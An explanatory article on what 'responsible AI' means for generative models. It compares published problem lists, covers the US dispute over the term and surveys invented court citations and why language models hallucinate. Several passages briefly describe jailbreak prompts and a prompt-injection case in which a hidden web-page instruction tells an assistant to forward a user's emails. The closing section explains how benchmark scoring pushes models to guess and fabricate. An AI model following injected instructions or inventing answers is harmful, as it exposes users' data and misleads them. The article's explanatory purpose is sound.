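# Responsible AI as a goal for generative models

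## What it means to call a generative model responsible

Responsible AI is the goal of making artificial-intelligence systems meet stated ethical and social requirements, together with the practices meant to achieve it. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI*, date the earliest literature on it to around 2017. At that time, most of the systems that raised ethical concerns sorted people or predicted events, for example by scoring loan applicants or looking for tumours in scans. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers, companies and governments extended the phrase to generative models, systems trained on large amounts of data to produce new text, images, sound, video or code on request. They did so before its meaning was settled, and people now use it for at least three different things.

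### From training data to an answer

The most widely used generative models are language models, which produce text one piece at a time. The pieces, called tokens, are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of many steps, where x₁ is the first token, x₂ the second and so on:

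P(answer | request) = P(x₁ | request) × P(x₂ | request, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | request, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The developer, the organisation that trains the model, first runs it over an enormous body of text. At each position the model predicts the next token and incurs a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6. Software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to reduce the total penalty. This procedure separates true sentences from false ones, and kind remarks from slurs, only so far as the difference shows up in what people have written. Many image and video generators are trained differently. The developer adds noise to pictures in small steps and trains the model to undo it, so that the model can later start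 from pure noise and produce a picture that fits a description.

After this first stage, a language model can continue text but is a poor assistant. To make it a better one, developers put it through post-training. They train it on examples of good answers, then have people (or another model working from written principles) compare pairs of answers, and train the model to give the kind that raters prefer. Post-training shapes the model's tone and is the main reason it declines some requests.

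The developer may offer the model directly to users or sell access to a deployer, an organisation that builds it into its own product, such as a tutoring app or a bank's help desk. Deployers usually add standing instructions that users never see. They may also connect the model to their own documents or to tools such as a web browser, and add a safety filter, a separate program that checks requests or outputs and blocks some of them. What a user reads then depends on choices by at least two organisations and on what the user typed.

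### Why open-ended output is hard to vouch for

A credit-scoring model takes in a fixed set of facts about a person and returns a number. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives an example of responsible practice: a bank audits such a model before using it, comparing approval rates and error rates across demographic groups. The bank can do this because every output is the same kind of number, and because borrowers later repay or default. A model that looks for tumours is harder to check, but a biopsy eventually gives a yes or no answer.

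A generative model's reply to "help me write to my landlord" is not a yes or no, and nobody can list every possible reply. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different strings of 100 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to inspect. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Responsible?*, a survey of responsible generative AI, count this among several difficulties new to generative models, since earlier writers developed the principles of responsible AI for predictive systems.

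Random drawing adds a second difficulty. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 94% and "Sydney" 5%. A tester who asks once will most likely see the right answer and pass the model, but if a million users ask, about 50,000 will read that the capital is Sydney. A deployer can remove the randomness by setting the program to always take the most probable token, but a slight rewording of the question may still change the answer.

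Context also matters, because the same sentence about the maximum dose of a painkiller may be useful to a nurse and dangerous to a teenager in distress. Models that use tools have an even wider range of outputs, including sent emails and completed purchases. A test of a generative model can therefore cover only a sample of its possible outputs, and someone has to judge each output in the sample by a standard that others might dispute.

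### Behaviour, practices and answerability

If a pharmacy chain put a chatbot on its website, people would use the word "responsible" when discussing three different questions. A customer might want to know whether the chatbot's answers about doses are correct and suitably cautious. A regulator might ask whether the chain tested the chatbot before launch and still checks it. A lawyer will ask who pays if somebody is harmed.

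*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of large models that developers adapt to many uses, describes responsibility as the "alignment" of what a model does with "ethical principles and societal values", including fairness, privacy, security and transparency. It distinguishes this from reliability, which means that a model does its intended job accurately, consistently and robustly. By this distinction, a chatbot that gets a dose wrong is unreliable, while one that gives worse advice to customers who write in dialect is irresponsible. The survey covers only models used as their developers intend and leaves deliberate misuse, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, to other work. This is a large omission, because much of the public anger at generative models is about the vile content that users can get by asking for it.

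Regulators treat responsible AI as something an organisation does. Stanford HAI defines it as a "set of practices and governance mechanisms" for ensuring that AI systems are safe, fair and beneficial and perform as intended. Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, makes the human role explicit by defining it as "practices undertaken by humans" to design, develop, deploy and govern AI systems in line with fundamental values. Practices appeal partly because surveyors can count them. In Stanford HAI's figures, the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in a year. In 2025 the AI Incident Database, a public record of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, listed 362 incidents, up from 233 the year before. The two trends are compatible, since companies deployed more systems and journalists were watching more closely, but they show that counting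 policies is a poor way to judge behaviour. Ruster points to an older warning from Weaver, Treviño and Cochran, whose study of ethics programmes at Fortune 1000 companies in the 1990s found that most firms had adopted the low-cost measures, such as written codes, but differed widely in how far they acted on them.

Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist at Umeå University, argues in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the people and organisations around an AI system need to be responsible, rather than the system itself. Responsible AI, in this view, requires them to be more accountable, both for what their systems do and for the decision to use AI in a given setting at all. It does not let them hand their responsibility to machines.

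Taken literally, Dignum and Yang and colleagues contradict each other, because Yang and colleagues attribute to the model the property that Dignum says it need not have. In practice, writers switch between the meanings. Dignum also demands, in the conclusion, that AI systems be able to take societal values into account and explain their reasoning, which is a demand on behaviour. Stanford HAI's definition is about practices, but the first layer of its framework covers properties that systems should have, and the last covers accountability and liability. Its example for the last layer is a platform that names an owner for a high-risk system, records who may approve a release, and keeps procedures for compensating people.

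The choice of definition also determines which faults count as failures of responsibility. Stanford HAI includes reliability and factual accuracy among the dimensions of responsible AI, so the pharmacy's wrong dose is a failure of responsibility under its definition but a different kind of failure under Yang and colleagues' definition. A company may report good results on "responsibility" simply because it chose the narrower definition.

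### A definition built from the literature

In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen (2024) tried to define the term by reviewing what researchers had already written. In December 2021 they searched four databases for papers from 2020 and 2021 that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "ethic", "explain" or "trust" and with "privacy". They kept 254 of the 10,313 papers they found. Only five of those set out what makes AI "responsible", each with a list of terms. All five lists included fairness, accountability and transparency, and four included privacy.

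They then merged terms they thought overlapped. They put fairness and accountability under ethics, put soundness under security and safety, and treated transparency as a synonym for explainability. While reading, they noticed that "responsible AI" was "often used interchangeably" with "ethical AI" and "trustworthy AI", and that "human-centered AI" meant something similar. So they gathered definitions of those terms too and compared the four sets. Eight terms, 24% of the total, occurred in all four: explainability, safety, fairness, accountability, ethics, security, privacy and transparency.

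Under the resulting definition, responsible AI is "human-centered" and earns users' trust through "ethical ways of decision making". Its decisions are unbiased and fair, accountable, well-intentioned, non-discriminating and consistent with laws and norms. Automated decisions must be explainable to users "while always preserving users privacy through a secure implementation".

The search method limits what one can conclude from the definition. The search string contained ethics, explanation, trust and privacy, and four of the definition's six headings are ethical, explainable, trustworthy and privacy-preserving. The search would have missed a paper that discussed responsible AI mainly in terms of, say, labour conditions or copyright. The string also lacked the word "responsible", so the finding that only five papers defined it is less informative than it seems. The search closed almost a year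 before ChatGPT appeared, and the definition is about decisions such as loan refusals, so it fits poems and generated photographs badly.

The observation that the terms are used interchangeably is better supported by other work. Dignum introduces the subject as "Responsible AI (or Ethical AI, or Trustworthy AI)", as if the terms were interchangeable. Zhang and colleagues collected 17,799 research articles on the subject by searching for words like "fair", "privacy" and "accountable", and found that only 380 of them, about 2%, used the phrase "responsible AI". They report that there is no consensus on what the phrase means. Their own definition, which adds industry standards to Dignum's, requires AI systems to act according to human values and developers to be accountable for the effects.

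### Safety, alignment and "responsible scaling"

Responsible AI overlaps with alignment and AI safety. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals and values people intend it to have, and much of post-training is alignment work. AI safety is the wider effort to prevent AI systems from causing harm, including accidents with ordinary products and the loss of human control over very capable systems.

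Writers differ on how responsibility, alignment, safety and ethics relate. Yang and colleagues use the word "alignment" to define responsibility, then treat alignment as one of nine topics in their survey, alongside fairness and privacy. Stanford HAI treats safety as one of many dimensions of responsible AI. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, regards responsible, aligned and ethical AI as related names for different concerns, and complains that large technology companies use all of them in their advertising.

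Responsibility and alignment differ partly in whose aims count. A model that follows its deployer's instructions exactly is aligned with the deployer, but if those instructions are to keep lonely customers talking for as long as possible, few people would call the product responsible. Research on responsible AI grew out of concerns about discrimination, privacy and opaque decisions in products already on the market, whereas many safety and alignment researchers have been more concerned with systems more capable than today's.

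"Responsible scaling" extends the word to catastrophes that could kill thousands of people. Scaling means training larger models with more data and computing power. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments to strengthen its safeguards as its models gained dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon. Other developers have comparable policies under other names. A company could keep all such commitments even if its chatbot gave unfair or false answers, and its policy could still require it to hold back a scrupulously fair model.

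### The objection that only agents can be responsible

In 2023 the Australian government held a consultation titled "Safe and responsible AI in Australia". The NSW Ombudsman (2023), who investigates complaints against public authorities in New South Wales, objected to the title in part of the reply. The Ombudsman argues that responsibility needs a person who bears it, others to whom that person is responsible, something for which the person is responsible, and norms by which to judge. Software is not a person in law or morality, and so "there is no such thing as 'Responsible AI'". The Ombudsman adds that people talk about responsible lending by banks but never about responsible loans. The worry is that attaching responsibility to the software makes it easier to forget to ask who is responsible, to whom and for what. The phrase also suggests that a system only needs to pass a checklist once,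 when a system that was appropriate at launch may become harmful as people find new uses for it.

Most philosophers accept the premise. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard view as being that AI systems are not moral agents, though writers give different reasons for it, such as that machines lack sentience, consciousness, understanding, or the capacity to act from reasons of their own. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) applies the argument to language models. Keshet holds that moral responsibility requires an agent that takes on commitments and treats its acts as its own. A language model maps inputs to probabilities, and drawing a token at random adds variety without adding a choice. On this view, when the model in the earlier example produces "Sydney", nothing has decided to mislead anyone. The point about randomness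 is correct but matters little to the argument, because Keshet's conclusion would be the same for a program that always took the likeliest token. The argument depends mainly on the claim about commitments, which critics dispute.

Constantinescu, Voinea and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding responsibility in Responsible AI*, describe dissenting views on whether machines can be responsible. Some philosophers treat moral agency as a matter of degree, so that a machine could bear part of the responsibility. Others think a machine would have a claim to some form of responsibility if nobody could tell its conduct from that of a moral person. *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020) notes that the concept of responsible AI, despite its name, puts the blame mainly on developers and manufacturers, and leaves open that courts or the public might one day hold AI systems responsible alongside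 people. It is unclear what holding them responsible would involve, and Sifakis remarks that it makes no sense to put a machine in jail.

The objection goes too far in one respect, since a chatbot can be responsible for an injury in the sense of causing it, as an icy road can. Porter and colleagues, adapting the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, distinguish this sense from three others: having duties that come with a role, being legally liable, and being open to moral praise or blame. On their account, only people and institutions can be responsible in those three senses.

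The usual reply is that the phrase isn't meant literally. People call a breakfast healthy because of what it does for whoever eats it, not because the breakfast is in good health. "Responsible AI" would likewise be short for what the makers and users of a system owe to others, which is roughly Dignum's position. How well this reply works depends on which of the three meanings is intended.

The word "responsible" applies easily to practices. Porter and colleagues place responsible AI policies under the duties that come with a role, and the Ombudsman accepts "responsible AI development" and "responsible use of AI" because both phrases imply that someone is developing or using the AI.

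For answerability the reply is right in principle, but the shorthand leaves out the part that anyone with a grievance needs. "Its makers" covers a developer and a deployer, and perhaps a supplier of data, and the pharmacy's injured customer wants to know which of them to write to. Stanford HAI calls the ownership of AI systems "ill-specified" between the companies that develop them and those who buy them. Spelling out the duties doesn't finish the job either. Porter and colleagues stress that having a duty attached to one's role does not by itself make one liable when something goes wrong, so a company can truthfully say that it practises responsible AI and in the same week deny that it owes a particular customer anything. (Some philosophers fear that with systems nobody can fully predict there may be no one whom it is fair to blame, a problem known as the responsibility gap.)

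The reply that "responsible" is short for what a model's makers owe fails, as it stands, when the word is applied to behaviour. Suppose one developer tests for a year and releases a model that still gives worse advice to people who write in dialect, while another skips the tests and by luck releases a model that treats everyone alike. By Yang and colleagues' definition, the second model is more responsible on this point. If the word were short for what the makers owe, the first model would be more responsible. So when applied to behaviour, "responsible" describes a model's outputs and could be replaced by "well-behaved".

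A defender could repair the reply by saying that good behaviour by the model is what its makers owe. That seems right, but it turns the model's behaviour into evidence about its makers, and that evidence comes from tests. Sifakis explains why a test that is sufficient for a person should not be sufficient for a machine. When someone passes a driving test, the examiner assumes that the candidate understands traffic rules, has some idea of what other drivers intend, and will face punishment for ignoring either. When a machine passes the same test, we learn only that its outputs matched a good driver's on that day. Sifakis concludes that trust requires evidence about how a system reasons as well as what it does.

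Engineers can test a car's brakes across nearly all the conditions they will ever meet, so nobody needs to ask whether the brakes understand braking. A generative model can't be tested this thoroughly, because it accepts any request and can produce more answers than anyone could list. Confidence in the model therefore depends almost entirely on inferring how it will handle untested requests from how it handled tested ones. Researchers may one day be able to support that inference by inspecting the model's internal workings. Until then, the support has to come largely from an organisation that keeps checking the model after release and takes responsibility for its failures.

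## The lists of problems that responsible AI is meant to solve

"Societal values" are too vague to test a model against, so researchers and officials have broken responsible AI down into more specific problems. Four of their lists, published between 2024 and 2026, have five, nine, twelve and fourteen entries. The lists agree on more than you would expect from their lengths, and many of the differences come from their different purposes.

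### Who wrote the lists, and how

The shortest list comes from a review of research. *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (Gu, 2024) gives five requirements for a responsible text or image generator. Its content should be truthful and should not be toxic, which for Gu includes being biased. The model should not comply with harmful instructions or reproduce its training data. Its output should also be identifiable, so that software can detect that a machine made it and ideally work out which one. Gu, a researcher at the University of Oxford, chose these five because both academics and companies cared about them, and describes them as "popular" but "not comprehensive". The list therefore reflects where research effort was going, and a serious harm that few engineers were studying was unlikely to be included.

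Gu also co-wrote the survey by Yang and colleagues, a group of about fifty university researchers. The survey covers literature available up to May 2025 and sorts it into nine "dimensions": bias and fairness, alignment, security, privacy, hallucination, uncertainty, distribution shift, explainability, and the detection of AI-generated content. Uncertainty here means whether a model can signal how likely it is to be wrong, and distribution shift means that a model is used in conditions unlike those in its training data. Each dimension is an established research field with its own chapter, which is why the list includes alignment, even though it is less a problem than a set of training methods for dealing with problems.

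The twelve-entry list comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government agency that develops measurements and technical standards. NIST published a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI in January 2023, and President Biden then ordered the agency to write a companion for generative models. That companion, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), is usually known by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile. NIST drew on public comments and an open working group, and wrote for organisations that build or use these models. About 35 pages of suggested actions follow the list, mainly on the four topics that the working group discussed: governance, the origin of content, testing before release, and the disclosure of incidents.

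NIST included only risks that already had some evidence behind them and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. Even so, the first entry on its list is help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which it describes as partly a future risk. Studies at the time had found that language models gave would-be attackers little more help than a search engine did. That finding applied to the models of 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

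Stanford HAI compiled the longest list to organise the chapter on responsible AI in its *AI Index Report 2026*. It took dimensions from earlier editions, added three (human agency, environmental sustainability, and human oversight) and matched each entry to supporting official documents, such as the OECD's AI principles. The fourteen entries form three layers: nine properties that systems should have, three kinds of risk control, and two entries on who oversees the system and answers for it. The list covers all AI, so its examples include a food chain's forecasts of customer demand. Four documents support the entry on fairness, but only NIST's framework supports the one on factual accuracy. The European Union, the OECD and UNESCO wrote their principles before chatbots made invented facts a common problem.

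### What the lists share and what they leave out

The table matches entries across the lists. This takes some judgement because the lists use different names for similar problems and some entries cover several problems. A dash means that a list has no entry for the problem.

| Problem | Gu | Yang and colleagues | Stanford HAI | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or invented content | Truthful content | Hallucination; uncertainty | Factuality and truthfulness | Confabulation; information integrity |
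| Bias and discrimination | Part of toxic content | Bias and fairness | Fairness and bias | Harmful bias or homogenization |
| Hateful, violent or sexual content | No toxic content | — | — | Dangerous, violent or hateful content; obscene, degrading or abusive content |
| Harmful requests and attacks | No compliance with harmful instructions | Security | Security; safety | Weapons information; information security |
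| Exposure of private or training data | No training-data content | Privacy | Privacy; data stewardship | Data privacy |
| Copying of protected works | Partly, under identifiable content | — | Partly, under data stewardship | Intellectual property |
| Generated content that passes for human work | Identifiable content | Detection of AI-generated content | Partly, under transparency | Partly, under information integrity |
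| Failure in unfamiliar conditions | — | Distribution shift | Robustness; validity and reliability | — |
| Outputs that nobody can explain | — | Explainability | Explainability; transparency and auditability | — |
| Over-reliance and loss of human choice | — | — | Autonomy and human agency; human oversight | Human-AI configuration |
| Environmental cost | — | — | Environmental sustainability | Environmental impacts |
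| Unclear accountability | — | — | Accountability and liability | Partly, under value chain |

All four lists include false content, bias, the exposure of data and some form of security. Even here the entries differ in breadth. For Gu, an untruthful output can be a picture containing an object that the user never asked for. NIST also counts an answer that contradicts an earlier one in the same conversation, and Stanford HAI wants models to volunteer their uncertainty. NIST says "confabulation" where most people say "hallucination", and notes a complaint from some commenters that the usual word makes the machine sound human. (People confabulate too, so it is unclear how much the change helps.)

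The lists differ on problems less directly tied to the generated text or picture. Only Yang and colleagues and Stanford HAI list explainability separately. NIST treats it as a quality of trustworthy systems that is relevant to several risks. Neither research survey has an entry for environmental impact or for the effects of prolonged use on people, whereas NIST was already warning in 2024 of "emotional entanglement" with AI systems. Only Stanford HAI lists accountability separately. NIST comes closest with a warning about "value chain" problems, which arise when an organisation builds a product from other companies' models and data and cannot tell where a fault came from.

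Gu's list lacks all of these, although NIST published in the same year. It omits them because its five requirements all concern output, as the survey's subtitle, "What to Generate and What Not", suggests. Someone reading a chatbot's answer cannot see how much electricity it took, why the model gave it, or who would pay compensation if it were wrong. Even bias fits this approach awkwardly, because a single output may not reveal it. One picture of a male surgeon is unobjectionable, but a hundred men in response to a hundred requests for "a surgeon" suggest a fault.

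The longer lists also have gaps. Stanford HAI's list of fourteen has no entry for hateful or sexual content, probably because it also has to fit loan scoring and factory control. None of the four lists has a separate entry for the harm a model can do by acting through tools, such as deleting files or spending a user's money, though Stanford HAI's broad entry on safety could cover it. Developers now sell models as agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, so a company working from any of these lists would have to add an entry for this harm or broaden an existing one.

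### Whether deliberate misuse counts

The lists differ most on whether they cover people who set out to do harm. Gu's third requirement is mainly about such people, while Yang and colleagues cover only intended use. In Gu's example, a user asks how to build a bomb and attaches an "adversarial prompt", extra text designed to get past the model's training to refuse (a jailbreak).

Their survey nevertheless has a chapter on security, with sections on attacks and defences. Some attacks do belong in a survey of intended use. Suppose an office worker asks an assistant to summarise a web page, and a stranger has hidden an instruction in the page to forward the worker's emails. The worker is using the assistant as intended. Gu covers this technique, called prompt injection, under harmful instructions. A jailbreak is harder to fit in, since the attacker is the user.

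There is a reasonable case for the narrower scope. A model's accuracy and fairness depend largely on its developer's choices, while the damage from misuse also depends on how many people want to cause harm, how hard they try and how the police respond. A survey that covered those factors too would be a different and much longer work. Gu co-wrote both surveys, which suggests that the boundary between them is partly a division of labour.

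The narrow scope is too generous to developers, though, as an account of what they owe. Unlike a knife maker, a developer can train its product to refuse some harmful uses, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. The model's response to such requests is therefore as much a product of training as its tendency to stereotype nurses. The developer also decides what counts as intended use. A company could forbid sexual images of real people in its terms of service, sell a product that makes them for anyone who asks directly, and then classify every such image as misuse.

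NIST includes misuse and suggests one way of grouping its twelve risks, into malfunctions of the model, misuse by people, and effects on society at large. Six of them fall under misuse, including weapons information, abusive images and cyberattacks. Data privacy appears in all three groups, because a model can leak an address by accident, a stalker can use the model to find one, and the collection of personal data for training affects everyone. NIST also puts over-reliance and emotional entanglement under misuse, which is odd because a lonely person who grows attached to a chatbot isn't really misusing it.

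The choice of scope affects how responsible a model looks. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" under ordinary use on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Every model tested performed worse on safety when testers tried jailbreaks. A developer whose scope covers only ordinary use could publish only the first result.

A developer that includes deliberate misuse in the scope of responsible AI has more to do. Before release, it needs people to attack the model on purpose, a practice called red teaming. After release, it needs safety filters and a way to notice accounts that keep probing for weaknesses. It also has to think hard before publishing a model's weights, because anyone who has them can train the refusals away. Some of these precautions will inconvenience honest users, because the model or its filters will sometimes refuse harmless requests.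 For a product open to the public, the wider scope is still better, since the developer can foresee the misuse and is well placed to reduce it. A company that reports a safety score should at least say whether anyone was trying to break the model when the score was measured.

### Whether a list can serve as a definition

All four lists might disappoint someone who wants to know what responsible AI is. A developer cannot learn from "no toxic content" who decides what is toxic, or from a list of requirements which one should take priority when two conflict.

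In a footnote on bias, NIST notes that calling something a harm presumes a baseline that the thing makes worse. A hospital might introduce a translation tool that is right 98% of the time for Spanish speakers and 85% of the time for Somali speakers, when neither group had any help before. Both groups are better off than they were without the tool, but Somali speakers get a worse service than Spanish speakers. NIST observes that people disagree about when such a gap is a harm because they disagree about the right comparison. It responds by highlighting examples in which someone ends up worse off than they would have been without an AI system. That is a sensible way to write guidance that most readers will accept, but it doesn't settle whether the hospital's tool harms Somali speakers.

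Even the shortest list can contain requirements that conflict. Accurate instructions for building a bomb satisfy Gu's first requirement and violate the third. Nearly everyone would agree on which requirement matters more in that case, but fewer would agree if the question were how extremist groups recruit teenagers, because either a recruiter or a worried teacher could ask it. Stanford HAI says that "there is no framework" for handling such trade-offs, though researchers have begun to measure some of them.

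A list of problems has a large advantage over a general definition of responsible AI because people can test models against it. An experiment can establish how often a model invents facts, but not whether it is aligned with societal values. On one recent benchmark in Stanford HAI's report, 26 leading models had hallucination rates ranging from 22% to 94%. Two people who disagree about why truth matters can both use that result to choose a model. A list also makes omissions easy to spot, such as when a company reports on accuracy but not privacy. If a company promises only to be "responsible", readers have no specific items to check.

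This defence works better for some entries than for others. According to Stanford HAI, the standardised data needed to track progress over time do not exist for fairness, privacy or explainability, and two of those three are on every list. A test also needs a scoring rule, and whoever writes the rule for a bias benchmark has to decide which answers are biased, so the value judgement moves from the definition into the test. That is still some improvement, because outsiders can read a scoring rule and dispute it line by line. But a list of problems does not determine whose values the rule should reflect, and that question has become partisan in the United States.

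### The dispute over the term in the United States

In November 2023 NIST invited companies, universities and other organisations to join a consortium that would help develop ways to measure and test AI. In its call, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST asked for expertise in one or more of 17 areas, and listed "Responsible AI", "AI Safety" and "AI Fairness" as separate areas.

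In early 2025, under President Trump, Wired reported that NIST had sent its partner researchers a new agreement without those three terms. According to the version EMEA Tribune republished as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, the agreement asked partners to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also dropped work on tools to label synthetic content and trace where content came from, a task close to Gu's fifth requirement. By April, Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, wrote that the campaign against "ideological bias" had begun to reach government scientists and their partners.

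NIST's later documents support the main point of the report. In its current call for members, updated in October 2026, NIST asks for expertise in eleven areas. The words "responsible", "safety" and "fairness" are missing from the list, as are "trustworthy AI", red teaming and the study of how people and AI systems work together. Explainability remains, and security vulnerabilities are new. The list also has "super intelligence" where the 2023 list had "AI".

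The consortium's agreement with its members has also changed. In 2023 NIST said the consortium would promote the "responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026, contain the only statement that members may now make about their participation, which gives the aim as "innovative and secure development and use of AI".

Supporters of the change also say they want unbiased models, so the two sides differ over what bias is. In July 2025 Trump signed an order barring federal agencies from buying chatbots that display partisan bias. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the order's definition of such bias includes diversity, equity and inclusion, critical race theory and "transgenderism". Training a model to stop assuming that engineers are men falls under fairness in Stanford HAI's list, but a federal buyer might regard it as an ideological agenda.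 Smith (2025) disagrees in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, and is right about measurement, since people with different politics can count how often a model misunderstands speakers of a dialect and get the same result. NIST's footnote about baselines shows why counting alone cannot settle whether a gap between dialects is unacceptable.

People concerned with problems other than discrimination have also used the phrase "responsible AI". In February 2025, when NIST faced possible staff cuts, Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy warned that the government would lose its ability to spot nuclear and biological risks from AI. The Fortune (2025) article that reported his warning also quoted an argument that growing competition from China was a reason to give NIST what it needed "to drive responsible AI innovation".

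Despite the dispute, the Generative AI Profile was still available on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page in mid-2026. According to the page, a revision of the parent framework was under way. In July 2025 the White House had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the parent framework. In August 2026 NIST's website still carried the old text of the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), in which the core concepts of responsible AI are "human centricity, social responsibility, and sustainability". If NIST applied the White House's instruction to the profile as well, it would affect at least three of the twelve risks: information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts.

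Some of the work continues under other names. When NIST removed "Safety" from the consortium's title in May 2026, it announced six working groups. One will seek remedies for misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack in language models, which covers much of Gu's list. The group's stated purpose is to let intelligence analysts use the models with confidence. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the new vocabulary has changed the research. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST has never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, under either name.

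## Invented court citations and the requirement to be truthful

False content appears on all four lists, and some of its best-documented examples come from courts. When a lawyer cites a decision that does not exist, the other side has a strong reason to look it up, and the judge often puts the result in writing.

### Mata v. Avianca and the cases since

In 2023 lawyers at the firm Levidow, Levidow & Oberman were opposing the airline Avianca's motion to dismiss their client's injury claim. Their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases, so they asked ChatGPT for earlier decisions that supported their argument. They then filed a brief citing at least six decisions that no court had made, such as "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", with quotations. When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the firm's lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies of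 the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions. Castel also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He imposed the fine less for the original mistake than for what the lawyers did after others pointed it out, which he found to be in bad faith. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that appeals courts now quote Castel's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" to other lawyers.

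Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a real problem for courts. By the end of that year it held 712 decisions, about 90% of them written in 2025, according to *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the count at 2,334 on 23 November 2026.

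With a few exceptions, Charlotin adds a case to the database only if a court has found or implied that someone relied on AI-invented material. An opponent's accusation is not enough. The material is usually a made-up case, but it can also be a false quotation or a real case that the filing misdescribes. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. Vaquill, a legal software vendor, counted 1,492 American cases among the 2,184 listed in October 2026. Most of the people involved had no lawyer, but Hicks reports that more than 800 of the cases involved licensed lawyers.

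The number of cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mostly credits better models, but part of the fall may be due to the time decisions take to reach the database. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, as they seem to, 944 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026. The database held only 712 at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 of the older cases later, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too.

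Charlotin concludes that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". That may be right for courts, although nobody knows how many invented citations went unnoticed. Fewer people check citations outside the courts. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scholarly papers and estimated that at least 146,932 references from 2025 were to works that do not exist. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of them.

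### Why a language model invents

A legal citation has a regular form: two parties, a volume number, the abbreviated name of a series of law reports, a page and a year. A model trained on thousands of citations learns this form well, but the form doesn't determine which combinations of names and numbers belong to real cases. If a user asks for a case on a narrow point of airline law, a well-formed citation is a probable continuation whether or not such a case exists.

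Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Adam Kalai's date of birth, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as Kalai was born in the autumn.

Their explanation starts by comparing two tasks. One is to write a true statement. The other is to sort a mixture of statements, half true and half false, into valid and invalid. Anyone can turn a model that writes into one that sorts, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that wrote only true statements would therefore usually sort well too, and a model that cannot sort must make errors when it writes. The paper proves that

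error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (number of valid answers ÷ number of wrong answers) − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration, which is how far the model's probabilities differ from how often things occur in the training text. Ordinary training keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its training penalty by rescaling its probabilities. For a birthday that never appeared in the training text, sorting is no better than guessing and has an error rate of 50%. The second term is tiny, because there are 364 wrong dates and only two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know"). The error rate in writing is therefore close to 100%.

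Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how many facts are missing in this way. The share of a sample made up of things seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next thing will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, then about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will probably be new to the model, and it should get at least roughly that share wrong. With 100 million training examples, corrections for chance and for the limited number of dates lower this bound by about two percentage points, to 18% minus δ.

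Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears in so many places. Court decisions vary in how often they appear. Thousands of documents discuss a landmark ruling, but lawyers often need obscure ones, such as a routine ruling on a late baggage claim, which may appear in only one document.

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, and the errors in real text make the problem worse. The proof also covers only the first stage of training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a fixed list and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Invention is therefore avoidable, so they need a second explanation for why it persists after post-training.

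"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that benchmarks encourage models to make up answers. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, nine give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero. A developer who trains a model to do well on these benchmarks will get a model that guesses.

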